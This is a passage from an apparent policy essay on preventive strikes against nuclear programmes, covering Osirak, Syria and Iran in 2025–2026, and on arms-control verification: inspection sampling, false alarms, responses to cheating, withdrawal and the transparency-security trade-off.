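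Defenders of the attack point out that France never rebuilt the reactor and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Sceptics reply that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, particularly with French technicians and inspectors on site, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort. The best-known sceptical works include Dan Reiter's study of what he calls the "success" at Osiraq and Richard Betts's essay *The Osirak Fallacy*. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later used Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists to argue that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before 1981 and committed itself to a secret weapons programme only after the raid.

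The dispute is over what Iraq would have done if the reactor had been left intact. If Saddam was already set on a bomb, the raid closed one route to it and delayed him. If he was undecided, the raid may have persuaded him to build one. The Iraqi evidence supports the sceptics' view that he was undecided, since the big push for uranium enrichment came after the raid, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 war. But the evidence can't show how fast Iraq would have moved with both a reactor and an enrichment programme. In the illustrative model *d* is always positive, but Osirak suggests that it can fall to zero or below if an attack makes the victim more determined and leads it to hide its programme.

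In 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was building a reactor in its desert, apparently with North Korean help. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it, partly because American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel destroyed it alone on 6 September and stayed officially silent for a decade, which made it easier for Syria to deny everything and not retaliate. Syria had never declared the building, so no inspector had seen it before the strike. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. No sign of a replacement has been found, though the civil war that began that year would have made one difficult to build anyway.

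### The Iran deal and its collapse

Iran's case is a much longer test of the relation between inspection and attack. In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The negotiators aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. For Iran, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, excluding the work of turning the uranium into a weapon.

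Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), capped its stock of uranium at a low level of enrichment and sent most of what it had to Russia. It also accepted inspections that went far beyond the IAEA's usual ones (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). Inspectors could visit centrifuge workshops and, under the Additional Protocol, could ask for access to places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites.

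President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not restrict Iran's missiles. Whatever the merit of those objections, the deal clearly failed the condition that an arrangement should last through changes of government, since Iran accepted limits under one American president and lost the benefits under the next.

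Iran began to expand its nuclear programme in 2019. By June 2025 it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The association, a Washington group that favours negotiated limits, estimates that building a crude device would have taken some months more, and building a missile warhead a year or longer.

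Inspectors still watched the enrichment plants closely. They visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports, and would have noticed enrichment to weapons grade or the removal of material. But they could no longer see the rest of the programme. Since February 2021 Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It had also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities.

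Iran's critics and defenders could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same inspections. An alarm at an enrichment plant would have come months before Iran finished a weapon, but an attack after the alarm was becoming less likely to work. Iran would have spent those months at secret workshops, with uranium it could move in small canisters, so the attackers might have found nothing to hit.

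### The attacks of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing on the 13th, and the inspection never took place (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later.

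Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a weapon within months or a year, but he did not claim to have evidence that it had decided to. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one. The first Israeli raids hit Natanz, which held 102 of Iran's 126 centrifuge cascades (linked groups of machines), but not Fordow, which was too deep for Israeli bombs. Fordow was the more worrying site because it had made 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent over the previous quarter, while the pilot plant at Natanz had made 19. Uranium enriched to 90 percent counts as weapons grade, and 60 percent is close to that. On 22 June, Iranian time, the United States attacked Fordow with twelve of its largest conventional bombs and also struck Natanz and Isfahan.

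Trump said the programme was "obliterated". An early Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated the delay at a matter of months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The Arms Control Association points out that these figures may measure different things. Rebuilding all three sites would take years, but Iran would need only a small hidden plant and part of its existing uranium to return to the threshold of a weapon.

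The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran. Over the following months, Iran let inspectors into nearly all the facilities that the bombing had missed, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran kept them out of the bombed facilities, saying continuing threats made normal inspection legally and practically impossible.

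New talks opened in early 2026. An official told Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and not build up stocks of enriched uranium gas. Iran also offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* criticises the American side but concedes that the proposal, as presented, was too weak to be an effective barrier to a weapon, and that the negotiators never discussed verification in detail. The Omani mediator nevertheless said on 26 February that a deal was within reach.

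Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. He also mentioned its missiles and urged Iranians to take control of their country. Davenport finds no evidence for the rebuilding claim, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons. Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and energy plants in the Gulf states, so the attackers and their partners suffered considerable damage.

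Satellite images suggest that the 2026 raids did little new damage to Iran's enrichment plants and concentrated on sites connected with making a weapon, according to an analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post. After the raids, it was still unclear what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA could only estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the 2025 bombing began. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The estimated stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

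Later in June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By 13 November, when the agency circulated its next report, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

| | Under the 2015 deal | Early June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
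| Enrichment plants | Regular access | Almost daily inspection | No access; location of the Isfahan plant unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | None produced | Stock largely verified | Amount and whereabouts unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | Access | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Undeclared places | Access on request | No access since February 2021 | No access |

The attacks therefore removed machinery that inspectors could see but left uranium out of their sight. Some of the damage to inspection may outlast the war. The Business Times reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as legal cover for their strikes, and that a $20 million American reward for information about Iran's nuclear work has led it to suggest that inspectors might spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information. At the end of November Iran's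 nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Which programmes do states attack?

Individual cases show what motivated particular leaders. To look for a pattern across cases, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which features of the two states were associated with an attack or a plan for one. In a related chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states have targeted such facilities.

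States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the other state, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. All three factors plausibly raise *r*, the attacker's estimate of the danger, so the result fits the idea that distrust drives these decisions. Fuhrmann and Kreps thus show which states' success others fear, and Bas and Coe later found that attacks cluster when a programme looks close to success.

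More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted substantial harm to themselves when they thought the threat was serious enough. This may not carry over to major powers, because the study leaves out nuclear-armed targets, whose retaliation is much more dangerous. A government may also seriously consider an attack and then drop it for fear of retaliation, so any assessment of deterrence has to distinguish plans from attacks.

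Fox and colleagues reproduced the result on past conflict. Using the original data and code, they obtained the same estimate as Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2.845 with a standard error of about 1.006. This rules out a calculation error, but doesn't show that the result would hold with different cases or variables. There are so few attacks to explain that recoding a handful of cases could change the result.

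### How much can so few cases prove?

No major power has made a large, open attack on another's nuclear programme in peacetime. During the Second World War, however, the Allies repeatedly attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which supplied German nuclear research, first with saboteurs and then with bombers. They were already fighting Germany, so they had little more to lose by attacking the plant. Covert attacks are harder to rule out because successful sabotage between major powers might never become public.

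Three cases of restraint cannot show that such attacks are very unlikely. If leaders in this position attacked one time in five, three cases in a row would still pass without an attack about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The cases also aren't independent, since they involve the same rivalry and some of the same officials. The count also omits programmes that a state never began because it feared an attack.

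Why these powers held back is more informative than how often they did, and their reasons differed. Truman's advisers expected a ruinous war that would not even achieve its aim. Johnson's advisers had reason to think the Chinese bomb tolerable, and Soviet leaders in 1969 faced an opponent that could already retaliate. None of these leaders believed that the finished weapon would let their rival disarm them. If the advocates of an American race to superintelligence are right about what it could do, a rival would lack the reassurance that Johnson had in 1964, though it would still fear retaliation.

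The evidence that inspection alone does not prevent attack is stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough, and Osirak, Natanz and Fordow were all inspected and still attacked. Inspection may have failed in Iran because it covered too little. If so, access to the centrifuge workshops and to undeclared sites might have made Israel and the United States willing to wait. Or the attackers may have wanted things that inspection could not provide, such as an end to Iran's missiles or its government. The public justifications given in 2026 support this second explanation better than those given in 2025.

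The exceptions do not show that inspection is useless. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in many countries, and states almost never bomb them. Israel had threatened to attack Iran's enrichment plants before the JCPOA, but no state openly did so between January 2016, when the deal took effect, and May 2018, when the United States withdrew. Inspectors had wide access during this period, and the limits on enrichment would have given other governments about a year to respond if Iran had started producing material for a bomb. This is thin evidence because it covers one country for just over two years, and Israel may have held back mainly because the United States was a party to the agreement.

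## How surely must cheating be caught, how soon, and what must follow?

In the illustrative model, A could wait if it had a good enough chance of timely warning. American officials faced the same problem in deciding whether a treaty with the Soviet Union was worth signing. In the 1970s they required "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with the stricter test of "effective" verification and put more weight on on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that "effective" meant that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States could detect it in time to respond effectively and deny the violator the benefit.

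Nitze's definition doesn't require certainty, which the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification calls unobtainable. It also allows for breaches that don't matter much. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar clearly broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. Washington had good reason to protest, but verification had not failed by Nitze's standard.

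It is harder to judge significance when breaches accumulate. Between the world wars Germany announced the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built it at 41,700, and its cruiser Admiral Hipper exceeded its declared tonnage by almost half. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for an American institute sceptical of arms control, points out that warships are comparatively hard to conceal. Yet the British Admiralty understood the full extent of its error only when the Soviet navy shared its own estimate, seventeen months after the British sank the Bismarck.

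### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA has to turn "significant" and "in time" into figures that inspectors can use. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which gives the estimate of about ten bombs.

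To judge how soon cheating must be caught, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into metal weapon parts if it had already built and tested everything else. Its 2001 glossary also gives detection goals, which apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
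|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The target time for detecting the removal of plutonium metal is longer than a state would need to make it into weapon parts. A government that removed the metal the day after a monthly visit could finish the parts before the inspectors came back. It would still have to assemble the weapon, but the other side would have very little time to organise a response.

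Critics also consider the quantities too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would then have to detect much smaller losses, which is difficult in a plant that handles tonnes of material.

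These figures are a poor guide to what matters between major powers. A first bomb could transform a state's position, but one more would hardly change the balance between two states with hundreds. The IAEA's routine work also covers little of what major powers do. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, the agency draws conclusions only about selected facilities, under agreements those governments offered voluntarily. Two major powers would have to set their own threshold, and there is no agreed equivalent of 8 kilograms for a weapon that nobody has built yet.

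### How many visits are enough?

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites and a violation is taking place at one of them. Inspectors visit 100 sites each month, chosen afresh at random, and always recognise a violation when they see it. They have a 10 percent chance of visiting that site in any month. The chance that they miss it for twelve months in a row is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent, so they have about a 72 percent chance of finding the violation within a year.

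If B can finish its work in three months, inspectors have only a 27 percent chance of catching it in time. In the illustrative model, A needed a 38 percent chance of warning when *r* was 0.35 and 86 percent when *r* was 0.7. To reach those levels within three months, inspectors would have to visit about 150 sites a month in the first case and 480 in the second. The two sides could instead agree on limits that lengthen B's breakout time, but at 100 visits a month the chance of detection doesn't pass 86 percent until the nineteenth month.

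Inspectors could instead work through the list in a fixed order and reach every site within ten months. But if B knew the order, it could start cheating at a site right after a visit and go uninspected there for most of those ten months. With random visits, inspectors might never come to the site, but B could not count on any period without an inspection.

Inspectors are more likely to catch B if its secret programme needs several sites. If it used five of the 1,000 sites, they would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 79 percent chance within three months. B therefore has a reason to concentrate the work at fewer sites, or to put it somewhere that isn't on the list.

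### Why an alarm should lead to questions first

In the sampling example, inspectors made no mistakes. Suppose now that A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is cheating, and that the inspectors' test catches 90 percent of cheats but also raises an alarm against 5 percent of honest states. These error rates are realistic, since the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90 percent as a "high" detection probability for checks on nuclear accounts and puts the usual false-alarm rate at 5 percent or less.

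Imagine 2,000 cases like this one.

- In 100 cases the state is cheating. The test catches 90 of them and misses 10.
- In 1,900 cases the state is honest. The test wrongly raises an alarm in 95 of them and clears 1,805.
- Of the 185 alarms, 90 are real, so an alarm means cheating about 49 percent of the time.
- Of the 1,815 clean results, 10 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the suspicion from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

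If A attacked after every alarm, slightly more than half of its attacks would hit an honest state. Large inspection systems make the problem worse. At the same error rates, 100 random visits a month would produce about 60 false alarms a year. If cheating is happening at only one of the 1,000 sites, any alarm has less than a 2 percent chance of being real.

A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another alarm would raise the probability of cheating from 49 to about 94 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 9 percent. A second reading from the same faulty instrument would add almost nothing.

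The illustrative model can be extended to include false alarms. This version uses the earlier figures (*L* = 100, *d* = 0.6, *C* = 15) and assumes that a real cheat would certainly finish the weapon and exploit it. A's expected loss is 34.5 if it attacks at the first alarm, and 29.3 if it waits for a second check and attacks only when that also raises an alarm. Waiting is better as long as the later attack would still avert at least 48 percent of the loss. Clarification therefore has to be fast as well as accurate, because B may be moving its equipment in the meantime.

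In August 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it suspected of chemical-weapons work, partly because of a soil sample. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, notes that critics apparently remained unconvinced that the plant had any such role. Inspectors could have looked for the suspected chemicals while the building was standing, but the attack made the evidence much harder for both Washington and its critics to recover.

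The IAEA treats an alarm, which it calls an "anomaly", as the start of an inquiry. Anomalies include missing material, broken seals and refusals to let inspectors in. Under the agency's 2001 rules, inspectors fully met their goal at a facility only if they had resolved in good time every anomaly involving a significant quantity of nuclear material.

Clarification also depends on what the treaty forbids. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives the example of a proposed ban on making new fissile material (the plutonium or uranium at the core of a bomb) for weapons. An inspector who found a cask of this material would have to establish both its age and its purpose to know whether it violated the ban, because the state may have made it before the ban or for a permitted purpose.

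The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how clarification can fail. The United States said the missile broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied this, saying the range was under 500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that American officials raised their concerns in meetings from 2013 but did not call the treaty's special commission on compliance until October 2016. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could judge its range from features such as the size of its fuel tanks without learning unrelated secrets. Russia meanwhile deployed several battalions of the missile, and the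 United States left the treaty in 2019.

If the two governments had agreed beforehand that an unanswered question would count against the accused after, say, sixty days, Russia could not have gained years by denying the charge. But a short deadline could penalise an honest state, which may need more time to collect evidence or may refuse a visit to protect something unrelated.

### What about sites that nobody declared?

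These calculations cover only places that inspectors can visit. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a cheating state would do its forbidden work at an undeclared site and follow the rules at its declared ones. A clean result would then lower A's suspicion from 5 percent to only about 3 percent. More visits to the declared sites would not solve the problem, because even perfect inspection there would not detect work done elsewhere.

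The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a mixed route to a bomb. A state removes spent fuel from a declared store, extracts the plutonium secretly at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. Regular inspectors have two chances to catch this state before the material disappears, but none if a state hides every step, starting with its own unreported uranium. The agency therefore studies all plausible routes open to a state, without judging whether the state intends to take one.

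In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. How much this should reassure A depends on how likely the agency would have been to see such signs if the state had been cheating.

Challenge inspections let a state ask for a visit to a suspect site that the other side has not declared, though the inspectors still need to know where to go. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) finds that short-notice visits can deter cheating both by raising the chance of detection and by reducing what a state gains from it. A government that fears a sudden visit may have to keep its secret plant small, or stop work repeatedly to hide it.

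Powers can use satellites and other intelligence to detect cheating. American and Soviet treaties protected this monitoring, which diplomats called "national technical means" of verification. The parties promised not to interfere with it or hide treaty-related activity from it. They kept the right to obstruct spying on other matters, so the boundary between legitimate monitoring and espionage was very sensitive, as SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains. Satellites can detect a new building more easily than what people do inside it.

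Someone who works at a site may know about a violation there. A treaty can encourage insiders to report violations and protect them if they do, although that protection does little in a country whose government treats them as traitors. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological-weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council as fact. An insider's tip is most useful when it gives inspectors a site to visit, because they can then check the claim independently before governments act on it.

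### What should follow detection?

Even if the second check confirms the first and A is now sure that B is cheating, B may not care. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a Foreign Affairs article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?". Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé wanted governments to study just as carefully how a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction.

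Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forgot violations so quickly. As Roberts explains, he also saw a weakness in what he called restorative measures, by which the injured state merely regains the military position it would have had without the treaty. A state that faces nothing worse has little to lose by cheating, since it gains an advantage if nobody notices and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway.

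Let *G* be the value of successful cheating to B, *p* the chance that A detects it, and *P* the penalty A imposes on top of cancelling the gain. Without a penalty, B's average gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless detection is certain. The penalty deters B only if *pP* > (1 − *p*)*G*. If the chance of detection is 90 percent, the penalty must exceed a ninth of *G*. If it is 27 percent, as random inspection achieved over three months, the penalty must exceed about 2.7 times *G*.

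B will also consider whether A would respond. If B thinks that A would act on only one proven violation in three, a 90 percent chance of detection deters no better than a 30 percent chance with a guaranteed response. To deter B, the penalty then has to be 2.3 times the prize. In this example, A would gain far more by making its response believable than by buying better sensors.

Germany after the First World War is the clearest case of inspectors having good access but violations drawing no response. For several years the victors could inspect almost anywhere in the country, and they had evidence of violations. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, whom Dodge quotes, concluded that after 1925 there was no general will to enforce the treaty. The problem was still familiar in October 1983, when national security adviser William Clark sent Reagan a memorandum, *Soviet Violations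 of Arms Control Agreements*, whose full title ended with "So What?".

Dodge argues that a democratic government that has promoted a treaty doesn't want to tell voters that the other side is breaking it, so it delays the accusation and then the response. This is plausible, although officials may also delay because the evidence is ambiguous or because publishing it would expose a source. Her examples are mostly violations, so they can't show how often states comply. Roberts finds that the treaties have secured a good deal of compliance from many states, but he knows of few cases in which anyone restored compliance after a serious breach without a change of regime.

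### Would any response work against a major power?

Several treaties make the UN Security Council the last resort for violations. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, even one aimed at itself. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar case involved a violator with a veto. If the United States or China broke an agreement with the other, the injured state would have to rely on its own measures and those of its friends.

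Consultation is the easiest response to begin because it needs nobody's permission. It is the right response to a first alarm, but B can keep building while it talks. The Soviet Union admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation only in 1989, six years after its discovery. Dodge attributes the admission more to political change in Moscow than to American pressure.

A can also suspend its own limits. The threat to do so is believable because A stands to gain from it and no one can veto it. In Iklé's terms this response is mainly restorative, and its speed depends on what A has kept ready. Before the Senate approved New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the State Department said the United States could load many extra warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, allowing a "timely and very significant" response to Russian cheating. When Russia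 blocked inspections and then suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States withheld data and barred Russian inspectors in return, but it did not add the warheads.

Dodge sees this as proof that the promised response was empty. Two leading negotiators of the treaty, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, argued that Russia's suspension did not jeopardise supreme American interests. By Nitze's standard, their argument was defensible as long as Russia had not significantly exceeded the warhead limits. But without inspections, the United States was less and less able to tell whether Russia had done so.

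Suspending a treaty is no use to A if A doesn't want the weapon it forbids. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer Russian biological weapons by rebuilding the biological arsenal it gave up in 1969. It could prepare defences instead. During the INF dispute, Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended better tracking and interception of cruise missiles in eastern Europe, which would cancel Russia's gain without copying its violation. But a countermeasure that still needs years of development gives A no timely response, and this proposal relied partly on JLENS, an unfinished system of radars on tethered airships. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose from its base in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, and the programme soon lost most of its funding.

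Sanctions by a group of willing states avoid the veto, but they take time to organise and longer to hurt. Iklé expected them to influence cautious violators more than bold ones. Sanctions on a large economy are also expensive because the states imposing them also lose trade, and allies may not feel threatened enough to accept that loss. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Some allies may also doubt the evidence, as many American allies did when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Asia.

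A can penalise B faster by withdrawing benefits that B receives for complying, such as fuel, technology or access to a shared facility. If A controls the supply, it can cut B off within days without a vote. The threat is believable when carrying it out would do A little harm, and it is strong only when B cannot easily replace what it loses. A major power with its own industry can replace most things in time. It can also stockpile before it cheats, so a sudden rise in its purchases would be worth investigating.

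Force is the quickest response to cheating, but the least believable one against a nuclear-armed state. It is also what the agreement was meant to avoid. Roberts includes preemptive strikes among the possible responses to a violation only "in a world not dominated by mutual assured destruction", where each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Some writers on AI hope to rely instead on threats of limited sabotage, which might be easier to believe than threats of war.

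None of these responses is both quick and severe. A's best course is probably to prepare a sequence in which consultation begins at once, a supply stops if B has not answered within a fixed number of days, and A's own limits lapse soon after that. The first steps would do A so little harm that B can believe A will take them, and A does not have to win a new political argument at each stage. A mistaken alarm would start the same sequence, so A should be able to reverse each step.

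### What if the other side simply withdraws?

B may be able to get what it wants by withdrawing from the treaty instead of cheating. Most major arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period is three months in the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, and 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was six months in the INF Treaty.

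Whether the notice period is long enough depends on the breakout time. A state that already holds plutonium metal needs 7 to 10 days to make weapon parts, so it could do everything the treaty permits, give notice, and have a weapon soon after the notice expired. If it also expelled the inspectors on the first day, A would not know whether it had waited for the notice to expire before making the parts. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

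Major powers can also prepare to leave a treaty while they are still members. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. The test shows how soon a flight test can follow the end of a limit, though it was not a secret breakout, because the United States had suspended its obligations in February. IAEA planners have to consider that a nuclear-armed state might, without telling them, remove material it had voluntarily placed under inspection.

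Suppose monthly inspections take up to one month to reveal a violation, clarification takes two more, and A then needs six months to restart its own programme or field a countermeasure. B's breakout time must be at least nine months for A to respond in time. If B gives open notice, A can skip detection and clarification and needs only six months. A notice period lengthens this warning only if B keeps to the limits and lets inspectors confirm it until the period ends.

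Negotiators could write a longer notice period into the treaty, but this faces the commitment problem, because B might ignore the requirement once it had decided to leave. A year's notice may also create a deadline for A to attack, as an expected expulsion of the inspectors would.

Physical limits offer firmer protection. An Iranian government that abandoned the 2015 deal would still have had to replace the enriched uranium Iran had sent abroad.

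## Can a state prove compliance without exposing its secrets and targets?

Information that proves a state's compliance can also reveal its secrets or targets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who check whether B is keeping to a limit may also learn how B guards its sites, what else it does there and, as in the illustrative model, what A should hit in an attack.

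*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Coe and Vaynman ask why B doesn't remove the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, by letting A's inspectors go anywhere at any time.

### When does no level of monitoring work?

Their model also has a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm. In each period A either acts against B (by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms) or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to spend money on arming. Each attempt to arm has a small chance of success. If the attempt fails, A may detect it, and is more likely to do so if B is open. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race.

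A deal then has to meet two requirements.

- Transparency: A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating isn't worth the risk. The necessary chance is higher if B can arm quickly or if the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.
- Security: A must prefer the deal to attacking B with the help of what the inspectors have learned. B must also get at least as much from the deal as it would from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If these two minimum shares add up to more than there is to divide, one side will break the deal.

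The requirements can clash, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 100 and B could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so a deal can give A at most 55. Without B's cooperation, A has a 20 percent chance of catching B, and an attack is worth 40 to A. Deterring B requires a 70 percent chance of detection.

| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
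| Added value of an attack for each extra 10 points of detection | 2 | 4 |
| Value of an attack at 70 percent detection | 50 | 60 |
| Highest detection level at which A would keep the deal | 95 percent | 57.5 percent |
| Workable range | 70 to 95 percent | None |

In the severe case, B is safe from A at 50 percent detection, but A cannot rely on B. At 70 percent detection, A could rely on B, but A would do better by attacking.

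Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible if monitoring gives A no military advantage, even when B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A is no worse off militarily than it would be without a deal, and both sides save the cost of an arms race. Timely warning may still matter, because the model assumes that B can make only modest progress between one observation and the next, and so does not cover a programme that might leap to completion between two inspections.

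Coe and Vaynman also show in their online appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed in the model even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A therefore can't treat a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of cheating.

The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to visit places that hold other secrets. Factories that make fissile material are few and large, and they work slowly, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that B could do at many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on the weapons work alone would therefore need far more intrusive inspections than a ban on making the material.

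### The interwar powers and the superpowers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each could be monitored. Battleships took several years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on either would have needed inspectors.

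Britain resisted such inspections because they would have revealed its shortage of war material, which the head of the Admiralty described as the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits but expected them to notice large ones. The case of the Bismarck later showed that the Admiralty had been too confident. But the powers signed the naval treaties because of what they believed they could detect, so the episode supports the theory even though the belief was partly wrong.

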